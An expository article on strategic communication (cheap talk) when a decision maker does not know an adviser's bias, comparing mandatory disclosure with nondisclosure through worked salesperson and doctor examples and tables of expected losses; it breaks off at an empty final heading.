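# Strategic advice when the decision maker does not know the adviser's bias

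## Advice as a game, and what hiding the bias changes

Game theory studies strategic advice, in which an adviser knows a fact that a decision maker has to act on, and the two may want different actions. Sending a message has no direct effect on the adviser's payoff, and the messages commit neither party to anything and cannot be checked by the decision maker. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Much of the literature assumes that the decision maker knows the adviser's interests. In many real consultations the decision maker is unsure of them and has to judge the advice and the adviser at the same time.

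A salesperson in a computer shop is a simple example. After asking a few questions, the salesperson knows better than the customer how powerful a computer the customer needs. The shop pays a higher commission on some computers than on others, and the customer doesn't know the rates. The salesperson may recommend the expensive laptop because the customer's work is demanding, or because the commission is high. Patients are in much the same position with doctors, and savers with fund managers.

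The usual remedy is to make the commission public. In *Clearly Biased Experts*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008) list American laws based on this idea, including the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 for investment advisers and the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 for lobbyists. They quote the Federal Communications Commission's principle that "the public is entitled to know by whom it is persuaded". They also warn that disclosure may not improve the advice, since an adviser whose bias is public will adapt to that.

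### The rules of the game

The adviser observes the state θ, a number between 0 and 1. Here, θ is the power of the machine that would suit the customer best. The decision maker knows only that every value of θ is equally likely. The adviser sends a message, in any words, and the decision maker then chooses an action a, which is also a number.

Each party's loss is the square of the difference between the action taken and the action that party wants. The decision maker wants the action a to match the state θ and loses (a − θ)². The adviser wants the action to be θ + β and loses (a − θ − β)². The number β is the adviser's bias, which is positive if the adviser wants a higher action than is best for the decision maker and negative if the adviser wants a lower one. The size of the bias is b = |β|.

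Because the loss is squared error, the decision maker's best action is the average of the states still possible after the message, each weighted by its probability. A decision maker who has learned nothing chooses 1/2 and has an expected loss (the average squared error) of 1/12, or about 0.0833. Advice is useful only if it brings the expected loss below that figure.

The adviser and the customer both want a stronger machine when the customer's needs are greater, and their preferences differ only by β. A 2025 lecture on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare compares this to interest-rate policy, where some officials always want lower rates than others do, but all agree that rates should come down when the economy weakens. The model does not cover a seller who wants the highest price whatever the customer needs. Chakraborty and Harbaugh treat that case separately and find that such a seller's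 talk cannot influence the buyer when only one quantity is at stake.

An equilibrium is a pattern of messages and responses in which neither side gains by changing its own part. One equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling, exists whatever the adviser's bias. In it, the decision maker ignores every message, so the adviser has no reason to say anything useful.

### When the decision maker knows the bias

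Suppose the customer knows that the salesperson's bias is 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 from the recommendation would not recover the truth, because the salesperson would anticipate any correction and exaggerate more to offset it. A salesperson who observes 0.4 reports 0.5 to a customer who takes reports at face value, but 0.6 to one who subtracts 0.1. A more complicated code would not help either. If it let the customer recover the state exactly, a salesperson who observes 0.4 could send the message for 0.5 and get exactly the action the salesperson wants. Full honesty is therefore an equilibrium only when the bias is zero.

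Vaguer messages can still be credible. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium the adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the state. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to the paper, corrected errors in the published proof; the theorem still holds.) Coarse reports work because they rule out small exaggerations. The adviser can no longer push the action up by 0.1 and has to choose between the action for the true interval and the action for the next one up, which may be much too high even for a biased adviser.

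With two messages, the adviser says "low" when the state is below a cut t and "high" when it is above. A customer who hears "low" chooses the midpoint t/2, and one who hears "high" chooses (1 + t)/2. An adviser who observes a state exactly at the cut must be indifferent between the two actions, because otherwise advisers just to one side of it would want to switch messages. Under squared error, the adviser's preferred action, t + b, must then lie halfway between the two, so t = 1/2 − 2b.

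With b = 0.1, the cut falls at 0.3 and the two actions are 0.15 and 0.65. An adviser who observes 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both actions. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) work through this case in *Noisy talk* and give the decision maker's expected loss as 37/1200, or 0.0308, well under half the loss from babbling.

With more messages, the same indifference must hold at every cut, so each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. The halfway point between two neighbouring actions must be b above the cut, which requires the upper action to be 2b higher than it would be with equal intervals. Since the action is the midpoint of its interval, the interval must be 4b longer. (For a downward bias, the intervals lengthen towards 0 instead.) With N intervals, these extensions add up to 2N(N − 1)b. The whole range has length 1, so an equilibrium with N intervals exists only if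 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) restates this condition and uses the game as a benchmark for language models.

When N is the largest whole number that meets the condition, the decision maker's expected loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss that N equal intervals would leave. The second is the extra cost of the unequal lengths that the bias imposes. Some values:

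| Size of the bias, b | Most intervals possible | Cuts, for an upward bias | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | full revelation | 0 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.0308 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 |

At a bias of 1/4, the lower of two intervals shrinks to nothing and only babbling remains. The number of intervals is a rough guide to the quality of advice. At a bias of 0.04, for example, the fourth interval is 0.01 wide, and adding it lowers the loss only from 0.0135 to 0.0132.

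A known bias hurts the adviser too. The decision maker always responds with the average of the states that remain possible, so the average action across all cases equals the average state, and the adviser cannot raise it. In *Communicating Bias*, Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024) give the adviser's expected loss as the decision maker's loss plus b². When b = 0.1, the adviser's loss is 0.0408, but it would be 0.01 if the adviser could make a binding promise of honesty before learning the state. The adviser would want to make that promise but has no way to keep it credible once the state is known.

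### When only the adviser knows the bias

Suppose now that the decision maker can't see the adviser's commission and knows only which biases are possible and how likely each one is. The bias is independent of the state, and the adviser knows both θ and β. The decision maker now has two unknowns instead of one, but squared error combines them into a single number.

The adviser's loss is (a − θ − β)². An adviser who could choose the action would choose x = θ + β. In terms of x, the loss is (a − x)², so the adviser's preferences over the decision maker's action depend on θ and β only through x.

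Suppose one salesperson earns no commission, has zero bias, and is serving a customer whose need is 0.5. Another has a bias of 0.2 and is serving a customer whose need is 0.3. Both have the same preferred action, x = 0.5. Between 0.4 and 0.7, both prefer 0.4 by the same margin. Any message that suits one suits the other equally well, so the customer cannot tell them apart by asking questions. They could behave differently only if they were indifferent between two actions, which happens only at isolated values of x, too rarely to affect the expected loss. Messages can therefore reveal only x or partial information about it.

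Suppose the two kinds of salesperson are equally common and the customer learns that x is 0.5. The need is then 0.5 or 0.3 with equal probability, and the best choice is 0.4. In general, a decision maker who knew x would choose x minus the average bias of all the advisers who share that x. This average, the expected bias at x, measures the conflict that remains when the bias is hidden, because it is the distance between what the adviser wants and what the decision maker would choose after learning everything the adviser could convey.

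The hidden-bias game can thus be analysed like the known-bias game, with x in place of the state and the expected bias at x in place of β, except that the expected bias usually varies with x. In the shop, x can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.2. If x is below 0.2, the adviser must be the one without a commission, since a commission would imply a need below zero, and the expected bias is 0. If x is above 1, the adviser must be the one with the commission, since needs don't exceed 1, and the expected bias is 0.2. In between, the expected bias is 0.1, or 0.05 if only one salesperson in four earns the commission. The conflict of interest can therefore be absent for some recommendations and severe for others, even though each salesperson's bias is fixed.

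Biases in opposite directions can even cancel. An adviser with bias +0.1 who observes 0.4 and an adviser with bias −0.1 who observes 0.6 both want x = 0.5. If they are equally likely, the expected bias at that x is zero, so a decision maker who learned x would choose 0.5, as both advisers want.

That decision maker would still be wrong by 0.1 every time, without knowing in which direction. This is the price of a hidden bias, and it can be separated from the rest of the loss. Once x is given, uncertainty about the state is the same thing as uncertainty about the bias, because θ = x − β. The expected loss under a hidden bias is therefore the sum of two parts:

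- the average squared distance between the action taken and the action the decision maker would take on knowing x;
- the average variance of the bias among advisers who share the same x.

The first part depends on how precisely the adviser communicates x, and communication is more precise when the expected bias is small. The adviser's messages cannot reduce the second part. Making the bias public eliminates the second part, but the precision of each adviser's messages then depends on that adviser's own bias instead of the average, and a larger bias means coarser messages. The possible biases and their probabilities determine which effect is larger, and so whether making the bias public helps.

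Less knowledge on the decision maker's side can lead to better advice, and Blume and colleagues found a comparable effect when the bias is fully public. In their model, the decision maker occasionally receives a random message instead of the one the adviser sent. With b = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 in 126, an equilibrium can have three intervals instead of at most two, and the expected loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300 even after counting the errors. A decision maker who hears "low" allows for a possible error by choosing a somewhat higher action, which is closer to what an upward-biased adviser wants. The adviser then has less reason to avoid saying "low". The gain is small, but it shows that making a message less clear does not always make the advice worse. When the bias is hidden, the decision maker makes the same kind of allowance even without transmission errors, because the message may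 have come from a different kind of adviser.

### Disclosure and nondisclosure

We can now compare two regimes, using the distinction that Li and Madarász (2008) drew in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*.

Under disclosure, the decision maker learns the adviser's true bias before the adviser gives advice, and the adviser knows this. The two then play the known-bias game. The expected loss is the average of the losses for the possible biases, weighted by their probabilities. If half the salespeople have no bias and half have a bias of 0.2, the expected loss under disclosure is half of 0 plus half of 0.0608, which is 0.0304.

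Under nondisclosure, the decision maker knows only how likely each possible bias is. The adviser can still say anything about the commission, but those statements are cheap talk, like the rest of the advice.

The disclosure regime needs an outside guarantee that the stated bias is true, such as a law with penalties or a record the adviser cannot alter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied a single adviser who has one of two possible biases and may announce it before learning the state. They proved that no equilibrium exists in which both kinds of adviser announce their bias truthfully, assuming that advisers do not randomise and that the decision maker does not ignore all the later advice.

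Their formulas show the difficulty with biases of 0.1 and 0.2. If an adviser admits to a bias of 0.2, the decision maker responds with 0.05 or 0.55, and the adviser's expected loss is 0.1008. If the same adviser claims a bias of 0.1, the decision maker responds with 0.15 or 0.65. The adviser can choose between those two actions to suit a bias of 0.2, which lowers the expected loss to 0.0658, so the adviser prefers to lie. The decision maker might try to deter this lie by ignoring anyone who claims the smaller bias. The more biased adviser would then be honest, but the less biased one would expect a loss of 0.0933 from honesty and only 0.0658 from claiming the larger bias. Whatever the decision maker offers in return for an honest announcement, at least one kind of adviser prefers to lie.

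The comparison also needs a rule for choosing an equilibrium, because each regime has several. *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* (2020), summarizing Crawford and Sobel's results, states that with a known bias there is exactly one equilibrium for every number of intervals from one up to the maximum. An adviser with b = 0.04 and a decision maker could therefore settle into any of four equilibria. Babbling is an equilibrium under both regimes, so a free choice of equilibrium could make either regime look useless. The convention is to compare the most informative equilibrium of each regime, meaning the one with the lowest expected loss for the decision maker.

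When the bias is known, there is a good argument for selecting the equilibrium with the most intervals. The adviser's expected loss is the decision maker's plus a constant, so before the state is known both would prefer that equilibrium. The argument is weaker when the bias is hidden, because a strongly biased adviser can gain from being mistaken for a milder one, and different kinds of adviser may rank the equilibria differently. Comparing the most informative equilibria therefore shows what the decision maker could hope for when the bias is known and when it is hidden. Experiments are needed to find out whether people actually reach those equilibria.

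### How economists came to the question

Crawford and Sobel assumed that both parties know the bias. Sobel dropped this assumption in 1985, in a model where an adviser gives advice repeatedly and the decision maker has to infer the adviser's motives from the record. Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque applied the idea to financial markets in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992), which concerns insiders and market gurus whose credibility is at stake. Stephen Morris developed it further in *Political Correctness* (2001), where even a well-meaning adviser may worry about looking biased. The adviser's reputation plays a large part in all three models.

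In *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, Morgan and Stocken (2003) studied stock reports when investors cannot tell whether an analyst's interests match their own, and showed that any such doubt rules out full revelation. A 2004 working paper, *To Disclose or Not to Disclose*, concluded that in its model disclosing the bias never benefits either party. Li and Madarász then compared mandatory disclosure with nondisclosure more generally and found that in many situations, though not all, both parties do better when the bias stays hidden. Li and Liu reviewed the theory and evidence in *Disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2024), and they describe the policy lessons they draw as preliminary.

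## An adviser who may lean either way

Patients often cannot tell which way a doctor leans. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a very conservative doctor who prescribes too little medicine, and others who want the patient to spend more on treatment than the illness requires. Let the state θ be the amount of treatment that would suit the patient best. One kind of doctor wants θ + b and the other θ − b. The patient, who is the decision maker, knows the size of the bias, b, and that the two kinds are equally common, but doesn't know which kind is giving the advice.

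*Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (Li and Liu, 2022) summarizes a theorem that Li and Madarász proved for this case. When all states are equally likely and losses are squared errors, as in the game described above, both parties are strictly better off if the bias stays hidden, as long as it is not too large. Chakraborty and Harbaugh omit the limit on size in their summary, which says that revealing the bias always hurts communication when its direction is uncertain. The case of even odds is a good worked example because the arithmetic is short and shows where the limit lies.

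### Two messages

Suppose first that the doctor can say only "low" or "high". The doctor cares only about how far the patient's action is from x = θ + β, so he says "high" when x is above the halfway point between the patient's two responses. The two kinds of doctor are symmetric, so the halfway point is 1/2. The upward-leaning doctor therefore says "high" when the state is above 1/2 − b, and the downward-leaning doctor when it is above 1/2 + b.

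A patient who hears "low" has to allow for both kinds. An upward-leaning doctor says it in states from 0 to 1/2 − b, which average (1/2 − b)/2. A downward-leaning doctor says it in states from 0 to 1/2 + b, which average (1/2 + b)/2. Since the downward-leaning doctor says "low" more often, the message comes from that kind with probability 1/2 + b and from the other with probability 1/2 − b. The patient's best response to "low" is the weighted average:

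(1/2 − b)²/2 + (1/2 + b)²/2 = 1/4 + b².

The best response to "high" is 3/4 − b² by the same reasoning. The halfway point between these responses is 1/2, as the doctors' behaviour requires, so this is an equilibrium.

This equilibrium exists for every b below 1/2. At b = 1/2, the upward-leaning doctor always says "high" and the downward-leaning doctor always says "low". The patient learns which way the doctor leans but nothing about the illness, and so responds to either message with 1/2. If the patient knows the bias, all communication already ends at b = 1/4.

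To get the patient's expected loss, subtract the variance of the action from the babbling loss of 1/12. The patient takes each of the two actions half the time and they are 1/2 − 2b² apart, so the loss is

1/12 − (1/4 − b²)² = 1/48 + b²/2 − b⁴.

With two intervals and a disclosed bias, the patient's loss is 1/48 + b². Hiding the direction of the bias removes slightly more than half of what the bias adds to the loss. At b = 0.1, the loss is 0.0257 when the direction is hidden and 0.0308 when it is disclosed. At b = 0.3, the loss is 0.0577 when the direction is hidden and 0.0833 when it is disclosed, the same as under babbling.

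The gain comes from how the patient responds. At b = 0.1, a patient who knows that the doctor leans upward responds to "low" with 0.15, and the doctor says "low" only up to a state of 0.3. When the direction is hidden, some "low" messages come from downward-leaning doctors whose patients need as much as 0.6, so the patient responds with 0.26. The upward-leaning doctor is then willing to say "low" up to a state of 0.4, which is closer to the even split at 1/2 that would give the patient the most information.

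When b is below about 0.073, a doctor with a disclosed bias can use three or more intervals, and the patient does better with those than with two messages from a doctor whose direction of bias is unknown. For biases this small, hiding the direction can beat disclosure only if the doctor uses more than two messages.

### As many messages as the doctor likes

A known bias limits the number of usable messages because each interval has to be 4b longer than the one below it. When the direction of the bias is hidden and both directions are equally likely, the expected bias at each x removes this limit.

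The doctor's ideal action x can lie anywhere between −b and 1 + b. If x is below b, the doctor must lean downward, since an upward-leaning doctor would have that ideal only if the patient's need were below zero, which is impossible. Likewise, the doctor must lean upward if x is above 1 − b. Between b and 1 − b, the two kinds of doctor are equally likely and their biases cancel on average. A patient who learned x in this range would therefore choose x, which is what both kinds of doctor want, so neither has a reason to exaggerate.

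With N messages, the cuts between neighbouring messages are evenly spaced. Call the lowest cut c and the spacing w. The patient responds to the lowest message with (c² + b²)/(2c) and to the next one with c + w/2. A doctor whose ideal is exactly c must be indifferent between the two responses, which gives w = c − b²/c. The condition 2c + (N − 2)w = 1 then fixes c. The patient's expected losses are:

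| Number of messages | Loss at b = 0.1 | Loss at b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 0.0257 | 0.0577 |
| 3 | 0.0157 | 0.0552 |
| 4 | 0.0124 | 0.0546 |
| 10 | 0.0092 | 0.0541 |
| No limit | 0.0087 | 0.0540 |
| *Bias disclosed, best equilibrium* | *0.0308* | *0.0833* |

In the equilibrium without a limit on messages, the doctor recommends some x from b to 1 − b, and the patient follows the recommendation. A doctor who wants less than b recommends b, and one who wants more than 1 − b recommends 1 − b.

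The patient has good reason to follow even these extreme recommendations. A recommendation of b comes from downward-leaning doctors whose patients have needs between 0 and 2b, which average b. The doctors would like the patient to take less, but no message would achieve that. They also could not divide these cases more finely. If doctors with ideals below some cut c < b sent a separate message, the patient would respond with (b + c)/2, which is above c. A doctor whose ideal was exactly c would prefer that response to any higher one, and so would not be indifferent between the two messages, as a cut requires. This is therefore the most informative equilibrium.

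Its loss has two sources. With probability 1 − 2b the recommendation lies strictly between the limits, and the patient's action is wrong by exactly b, in one direction or the other. With probability 2b the doctor gives one of the two extreme recommendations. The patient's need is then spread evenly over a range of length 2b, with a variance of b²/3. Together these give

(1 − 2b)b² + 2b · b²/3 = b² − (4/3)b³.

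This loss, b² − (4/3)b³, is lower than the loss under disclosure for every bias b below 1/2. When the bias is disclosed and there are two or more intervals, their unequal lengths alone add at least b² to the loss. With only one interval, the disclosed loss is 1/12, and b² − (4/3)b³ stays below 1/12 until b reaches 1/2. In this example, "not too large" therefore means below 1/2. Above that, advice is worthless whether or not the bias is public.

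Hiding the direction of the bias also reduces the largest possible error. When b = 0.1 and the direction is hidden, the patient's action is never wrong by more than 0.1. With a disclosed upward bias of 0.1, a patient who hears "high" chooses 0.65 but may need as much as 1, so the error can reach 0.35.

A patient who knew that the doctor leaned upward by 0.1 could do nearly as well by promising to follow every recommendation, since the loss would then be b², or 0.01. But the promise would not be credible, because the patient would be tempted to subtract 0.1. A patient who doesn't know the direction of the bias neither adds nor subtracts, so the doctor has no correction to anticipate.

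The result also holds for some measures of error other than the square. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the general finding as holding when the decision maker's payoff is concave enough, which means roughly that a large error must hurt enough compared with a small one. In the present example, it is enough for both parties to care about the average size of the error. At b = 0.1, the patient's average error is then 0.09 when the direction of the doctor's bias is hidden and 0.145 when it is disclosed. But a patient who cared only about getting the dose exactly right would respond to a recommendation of 0.5 by guessing 0.4 or 0.6, because 0.5 is certain to be wrong. The doctor could then no longer safely give an honest recommendation.

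### What the doctor gains

The doctor gains even more than the patient does. With a disclosed bias, the doctor's expected loss is the patient's loss plus b². With a hidden direction and no limit on messages, the doctor gets exactly the desired action whenever x lies between b and 1 − b and loses something only at the ends of the range, so the expected loss is (8/3)b³. At b = 0.1, the doctor's expected loss is 0.0027 with a hidden direction, compared with 0.0408 under disclosure. At b = 0.3, it is 0.072, compared with 0.1733.

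When b is 0.1, the doctor prefers nondisclosure even with only two messages, since the doctor's expected loss is then 0.0261. This matters for policy because neither kind of doctor would volunteer proof of a bias if silence left the patient thinking the two biases were equally likely.

An unproved statement about the bias would not be believable either. Suppose b = 0.1 and the patient believes whatever the doctor says about the direction of the bias. A patient who thinks the doctor leans downward responds to "low" with 0.35 and to "high" with 0.85. An upward-leaning doctor who claims to lean downward can choose between those responses, which reduces the doctor's expected loss from 0.0408 to 0.0208. Each kind of doctor would like to pass for the other, because patients adjust their responses against the bias they think the doctor has.

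### When one direction is more likely

The biases cancel completely only when the odds are even. If a share p of doctors lean upward, the expected bias between b and 1 − b is

pb − (1 − p)b = (2p − 1)b.

In that part of the range, each interval must now be 4(2p − 1)b longer than the one below it, by the same argument that gives 4b for a known upward bias. The number of messages is finite again, and the advice becomes coarser as p moves away from 1/2. The patient's losses in the most informative equilibrium are:

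| Share leaning upward | Expected bias in the middle, b = 0.1 | Most messages, b = 0.1 | Loss at b = 0.1 | Loss at b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | no limit | 0.0087 | 0.0540 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.0131 | 0.0572 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.0197 | 0.0614 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 3 | 0.0262 | 0.0693 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |

Under disclosure, the loss is 0.0308 at b = 0.1 and 0.0833 at b = 0.3, whatever the share of doctors leaning each way, because the patient learns each doctor's direction and both directions are equally harmful. At b = 0.1, odds of three to one halve the advantage of hiding the direction, and odds of nine to one cut it by about four fifths. The advantage disappears only when the patient is certain of the direction.

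The pattern agrees with Li's results in *To Disclose or Not to Disclose*. In that paper, every equilibrium divides the range into intervals, and the decision maker is better off when the possible biases are smaller or more evenly balanced.

Disclosure has a more drastic effect in the column for b = 0.3. If nine doctors in ten lean upward, a patient who doesn't know which way the doctor leans still learns something useful, but once every doctor has to declare a direction, the patient learns nothing from any of them. Li and Madarász also identify settings in which mandatory disclosure prevents meaningful communication.

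Opposite biases may also differ in size. If half the doctors have a bias of +0.1 and half have a bias of −0.05, the expected bias in the middle of the range is 0.025, which is smaller than either doctor's own. If the biases are +0.2 and −0.05, it is 0.075. The conflict is then much smaller for the doctor with the larger bias, but larger for the milder doctor, than it would be under disclosure. Li and Madarász similarly conclude that hiding the bias makes communication more precise for the more biased adviser, and that it may do so for the less biased one if the two lean in opposite directions. If both lean the same way, the average cannot be smaller than the milder bias.

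### Getting past babbling

These comparisons assume that doctor and patient play the most informative equilibrium. If they babble instead, hiding the direction of the doctor's bias gains nothing, and it could do harm if disclosure would have led them to a better equilibrium.

When the doctor is equally likely to be biased in either direction, nobody benefits from staying in a less informative equilibrium. The two kinds of doctor have equal and opposite biases, so before the state is known they rank the equilibria in the same order. At b = 0.1, a doctor of either kind expects a loss of 0.0933 from babbling, 0.0261 with two messages, 0.0132 with three and 0.0027 with no limit on the number of messages. The patient's losses fall in the same order. When one direction is more likely, the two kinds of doctor are no longer symmetric and may rank the equilibria differently.

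Two people who would both gain from better communication may still fail to achieve it, and several theorists have looked for reasons why they would succeed. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, assume that the two parties agree on the order of the messages, so that "high" never means less than "low". They then repeatedly rule out strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. With a known upward bias and equally likely states, only the equilibrium with the most intervals remains. They also study an "outward bias", where the adviser wants a higher action than the decision maker does in the highest state and a lower one in the lowest state. A similar procedure also eliminates babbling in this case.

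An adviser of unknown direction resembles an adviser with an outward bias. Under an outward bias, a doctor with a very low x wants less treatment than the patient would choose on learning x, and a doctor with a very high x wants more. Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, reports that an outward bias allows equilibria with any number of intervals, just as a hidden direction with even odds does. Gordon also shows that no equilibrium with finitely many intervals is stable, meaning that after certain small disturbances, the two parties' successive adjustments do not lead back to it. Gordon leaves open whether any equilibrium with infinitely many intervals is stable.

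These theorems don't apply directly to the doctor's case, because they concern a single known bias that varies with the state and assume that the decision maker's best action always rises with the adviser's information. The patient's best action falls at two values of x, one of which is b. When x is just below b, the patient's need is close to 2b. When x is just above b, the need may be close to either 0 or 2b, and the patient's best action drops to b.

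A small calculation suggests that the same forces still operate here. Take b = 0.1 and suppose that doctors start by switching from "low" to "high" when x is 0.7, far above the equilibrium value of 1/2. Patients learn what the words mean and respond to "low" with 0.357 and to "high" with 0.833. Doctors then do best to switch at 0.595. As patients and doctors continue to adjust, the switch point moves to 0.546, then to 0.522, and approaches 1/2. With two words and a shared understanding of which one indicates a higher x, the parties approach the informative equilibrium even from a poor start.

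If someone introduces the word "medium" and patients take it to mean exactly 0.5, every doctor whose x lies between 0.38 and 0.62 will prefer that response to the existing ones of 0.26 and 0.74. A more informative equilibrium then replaces the two-word one. The calculation assumes that doctors and patients respond perfectly to what the other did last, which real doctors and patients may not do.

### Who knows the odds

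The patient must also have some idea of how likely each direction is. This belief matters more here than the true frequencies. In the equilibrium without a limit on messages, the patient's expected loss is the same whether the doctor leans upward or downward. If every doctor leaned upward by 0.1, a patient who believed the odds were even and followed every recommendation would have an expected loss of 0.0087, much less than the 0.0308 for a patient who knew this.

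That patient is unlikely to stay ignorant for long. The treatment would nearly always be too strong, and a patient who noticed would start choosing a weaker one than the doctor recommended. Doctors who expected this would start to exaggerate, and the advice would deteriorate towards its quality under disclosure. Hiding the direction of the bias therefore helps only while the patient has no good evidence of which way doctors lean.

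Mistaken suspicion does harm in a different way. Suppose doctors are equally likely to lean upward or downward, but the patient believes that three in four lean upward. The patient then subtracts 0.05 from a recommendation in the middle of the range. If the doctor doesn't expect this, the patient's average squared error on such recommendations rises from 0.01 to 0.0125, a modest loss. A doctor who does expect it will recommend more, by an amount that depends on what the doctor thinks the patient believes.

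Miura and Yamashita (2018) base an objection on this kind of guesswork in *Divergent Interpretation and Divergent Prediction in Communication*. They point out that Li and Madarász, like most others who study uncertain biases, assume both parties know the probability of each bias and know that the other knows it too. Their example is a letter of recommendation that describes a candidate as "very good". An employer who trusts the writer may hire the candidate, but one who suspects flattery may not. A sincere writer who expects the employer to discount the praise will write "extremely good" instead, which makes the words harder for every employer to interpret.

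Miura and Yamashita model an adviser and a decision maker who both know that the bias is between −ε and +ε, but who may disagree about its exact value and about each other's beliefs. They consider equilibria in which the adviser tells the whole truth whenever both parties are sure that there is no bias and sure that the other is sure. They prove that for every ε, however small, there are patterns of belief under which, in every such equilibrium, any action can follow any state. The possible errors are limited if all decision makers interpret a message in the same way, or if all advisers predict the same reaction to it.

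The objection is strongest against hiding a small bias, where there is least to gain. At b = 0.01, the best equilibrium has a loss of about 0.0001 when the direction is hidden and 0.0033 when it is disclosed. A patient who gives up disclosure for that difference relies on shared knowledge of the odds, whereas a trustworthy public declaration would settle the bias for both sides. But the theorem shows only that very large errors are possible under some patterns of belief. It doesn't establish how common those patterns are or how often the errors would occur, so it gives no expected loss to compare with these figures. Its main version also allows the parties to hold beliefs that no common starting point could have produced. When Miura and Yamashita require a common starting point, they get a similar but formally weaker result, and only with additional assumptions.

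## An adviser known to push upward by an unknown amount

Customers usually know which way a salesperson on commission leans, but not how large the commission is. Suppose half the salespeople in the shop have a bias of 0.1 and half have a bias of 0.2. Two upward biases can't cancel the way the doctors' opposite biases did, so the case for hiding them is weaker. Hiding them can still help the customer on average, but it makes the less biased salespeople's advice worse, and for some pairs of biases disclosure is better.

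### Biases of 0.1 and 0.2

When the bias is hidden, both kinds of salesperson choose a message according to their ideal action, x = θ + β. Suppose they say "high" when x is above a cutoff c and "low" when it is below. The less biased salesperson then says "high" when the customer's need is above c − 0.1, and the more biased one does so when it is above c − 0.2. The customer responds to each message with the average need given that message, and c must lie halfway between the two responses. The only solution is c = 0.3545.

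The milder salesperson therefore says "low" for needs up to 0.2545, and the more biased one for needs up to 0.1545. A customer who hears "low" is probably talking to the milder kind (probability 0.62) and responds with 0.108. The response to "high" is 0.601. With these biases there is no equilibrium with three messages, so this two-message equilibrium is the most informative.

The customer's expected loss is 0.0439. If the bias were disclosed, the expected loss would be the average of 0.0308 and 0.0608, or 0.0458, so hiding the bias reduces it by about 4%. The gain comes entirely from the more biased salespeople. A customer who knows that the bias is 0.2 responds to "low" with 0.05, and the salesperson says "low" only for needs below 0.1. When the bias is hidden, the customer's response to "low" is higher, the salesperson says it more often, and the customer's loss with this kind of salesperson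 falls from 0.0608 to 0.0513. With the less biased salespeople, the loss rises from 0.0308 to 0.0365, because their cut moves from 0.3 to 0.2545, further from the even split at which the customer would learn most.

The salespeople's own losses change in the same directions. When their biases are unknown, the more biased salesperson's expected loss falls from 0.1008 to 0.0814, and the milder one's rises from 0.0408 to 0.0514. The milder salesperson would therefore like to be identified, whereas neither kind of doctor wanted to be identified in the case with even odds.

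### When disclosure does better

Hiding the bias is always better when every possible bias lies between 1/12 and 1/4. A known bias in this range allows exactly two intervals and gives a loss of 1/48 + b². If the average bias is B and its variance is V, the expected loss under disclosure is

1/48 + B² + V.

When the bias is hidden, let m be the overall probability of hearing "low". The two responses are then 1/2 − V/(2m(1 − m)) apart, which gives the customer an expected loss of

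1/12 − m(1 − m)/4 + V/2 − V²/(4m(1 − m)).

Since m is at least 1/2 − 2B, this loss is at most 1/48 + B² + V/2. Hiding the bias therefore reduces the loss by at least half the variance, whatever the probabilities of the different biases. With biases of 0.1 and 0.2, half the variance is 0.00125, and the loss falls by 0.0019.

Outside this range, the comparison can go either way. The table gives the customer's expected loss in the most informative equilibrium for several pairs of equally likely biases.

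| Possible biases | Milder adviser, disclosed | Milder adviser, hidden | More biased adviser, disclosed | More biased adviser, hidden | Average, disclosed | Average, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.08 | 0.0159 | 0.0193 | 0.0263 | 0.0219 | 0.0211 | 0.0206 |
| 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.0308 | 0.0365 | 0.0608 | 0.0513 | 0.0458 | 0.0439 |
| 0.10 and 0.25 | 0.0308 | 0.0393 | 0.0833 | 0.0644 | 0.0583 | 0.0518 |
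| 0.10 and 0.30 | 0.0308 | 0.0412 | 0.0833 | 0.0777 | 0.0583 | 0.0595 |
| 0.05 and 0.30 | 0.0159 | 0.0323 | 0.0833 | 0.0712 | 0.0496 | 0.0517 |

In every row, hiding the bias improves the more biased adviser's advice, as Li and Madarász find in general, and worsens the less biased adviser's advice. Whether the total effect is positive or negative depends on which change is larger.

The rows for 0.10 and 0.25 and for 0.10 and 0.30 differ only in the larger bias. Under disclosure, the customer already ignores an adviser with a bias of 0.25, so a larger bias does no further harm and the loss stays at 0.0583. When the bias is hidden, a larger bias makes the customer discount every "high" more heavily, including the milder adviser's. The loss then rises from 0.0518 to 0.0595, and disclosure becomes the better policy.

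Disclosure also helps the customer when the milder adviser can convey a lot of information. An adviser with a known bias of 0.05 can use three intervals of reasonable size. If the customer doesn't know whether the adviser's bias is 0.05 or 0.30, the loss with the milder adviser about doubles, from 0.0159 to 0.0323. The loss with the more biased adviser falls from 0.0833 to 0.0712, which isn't enough to make up for it.

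The hidden equilibrium in that last row has three messages, with responses of 0.016, 0.148 and 0.586. Only the milder adviser ever sends the lowest message, when the customer's need is below 0.032. An adviser with a bias of 0.30 never wants an action that low. Some advice can therefore reveal an undisclosed bias, but such advice is rare in this example.

### A continuous range of biases

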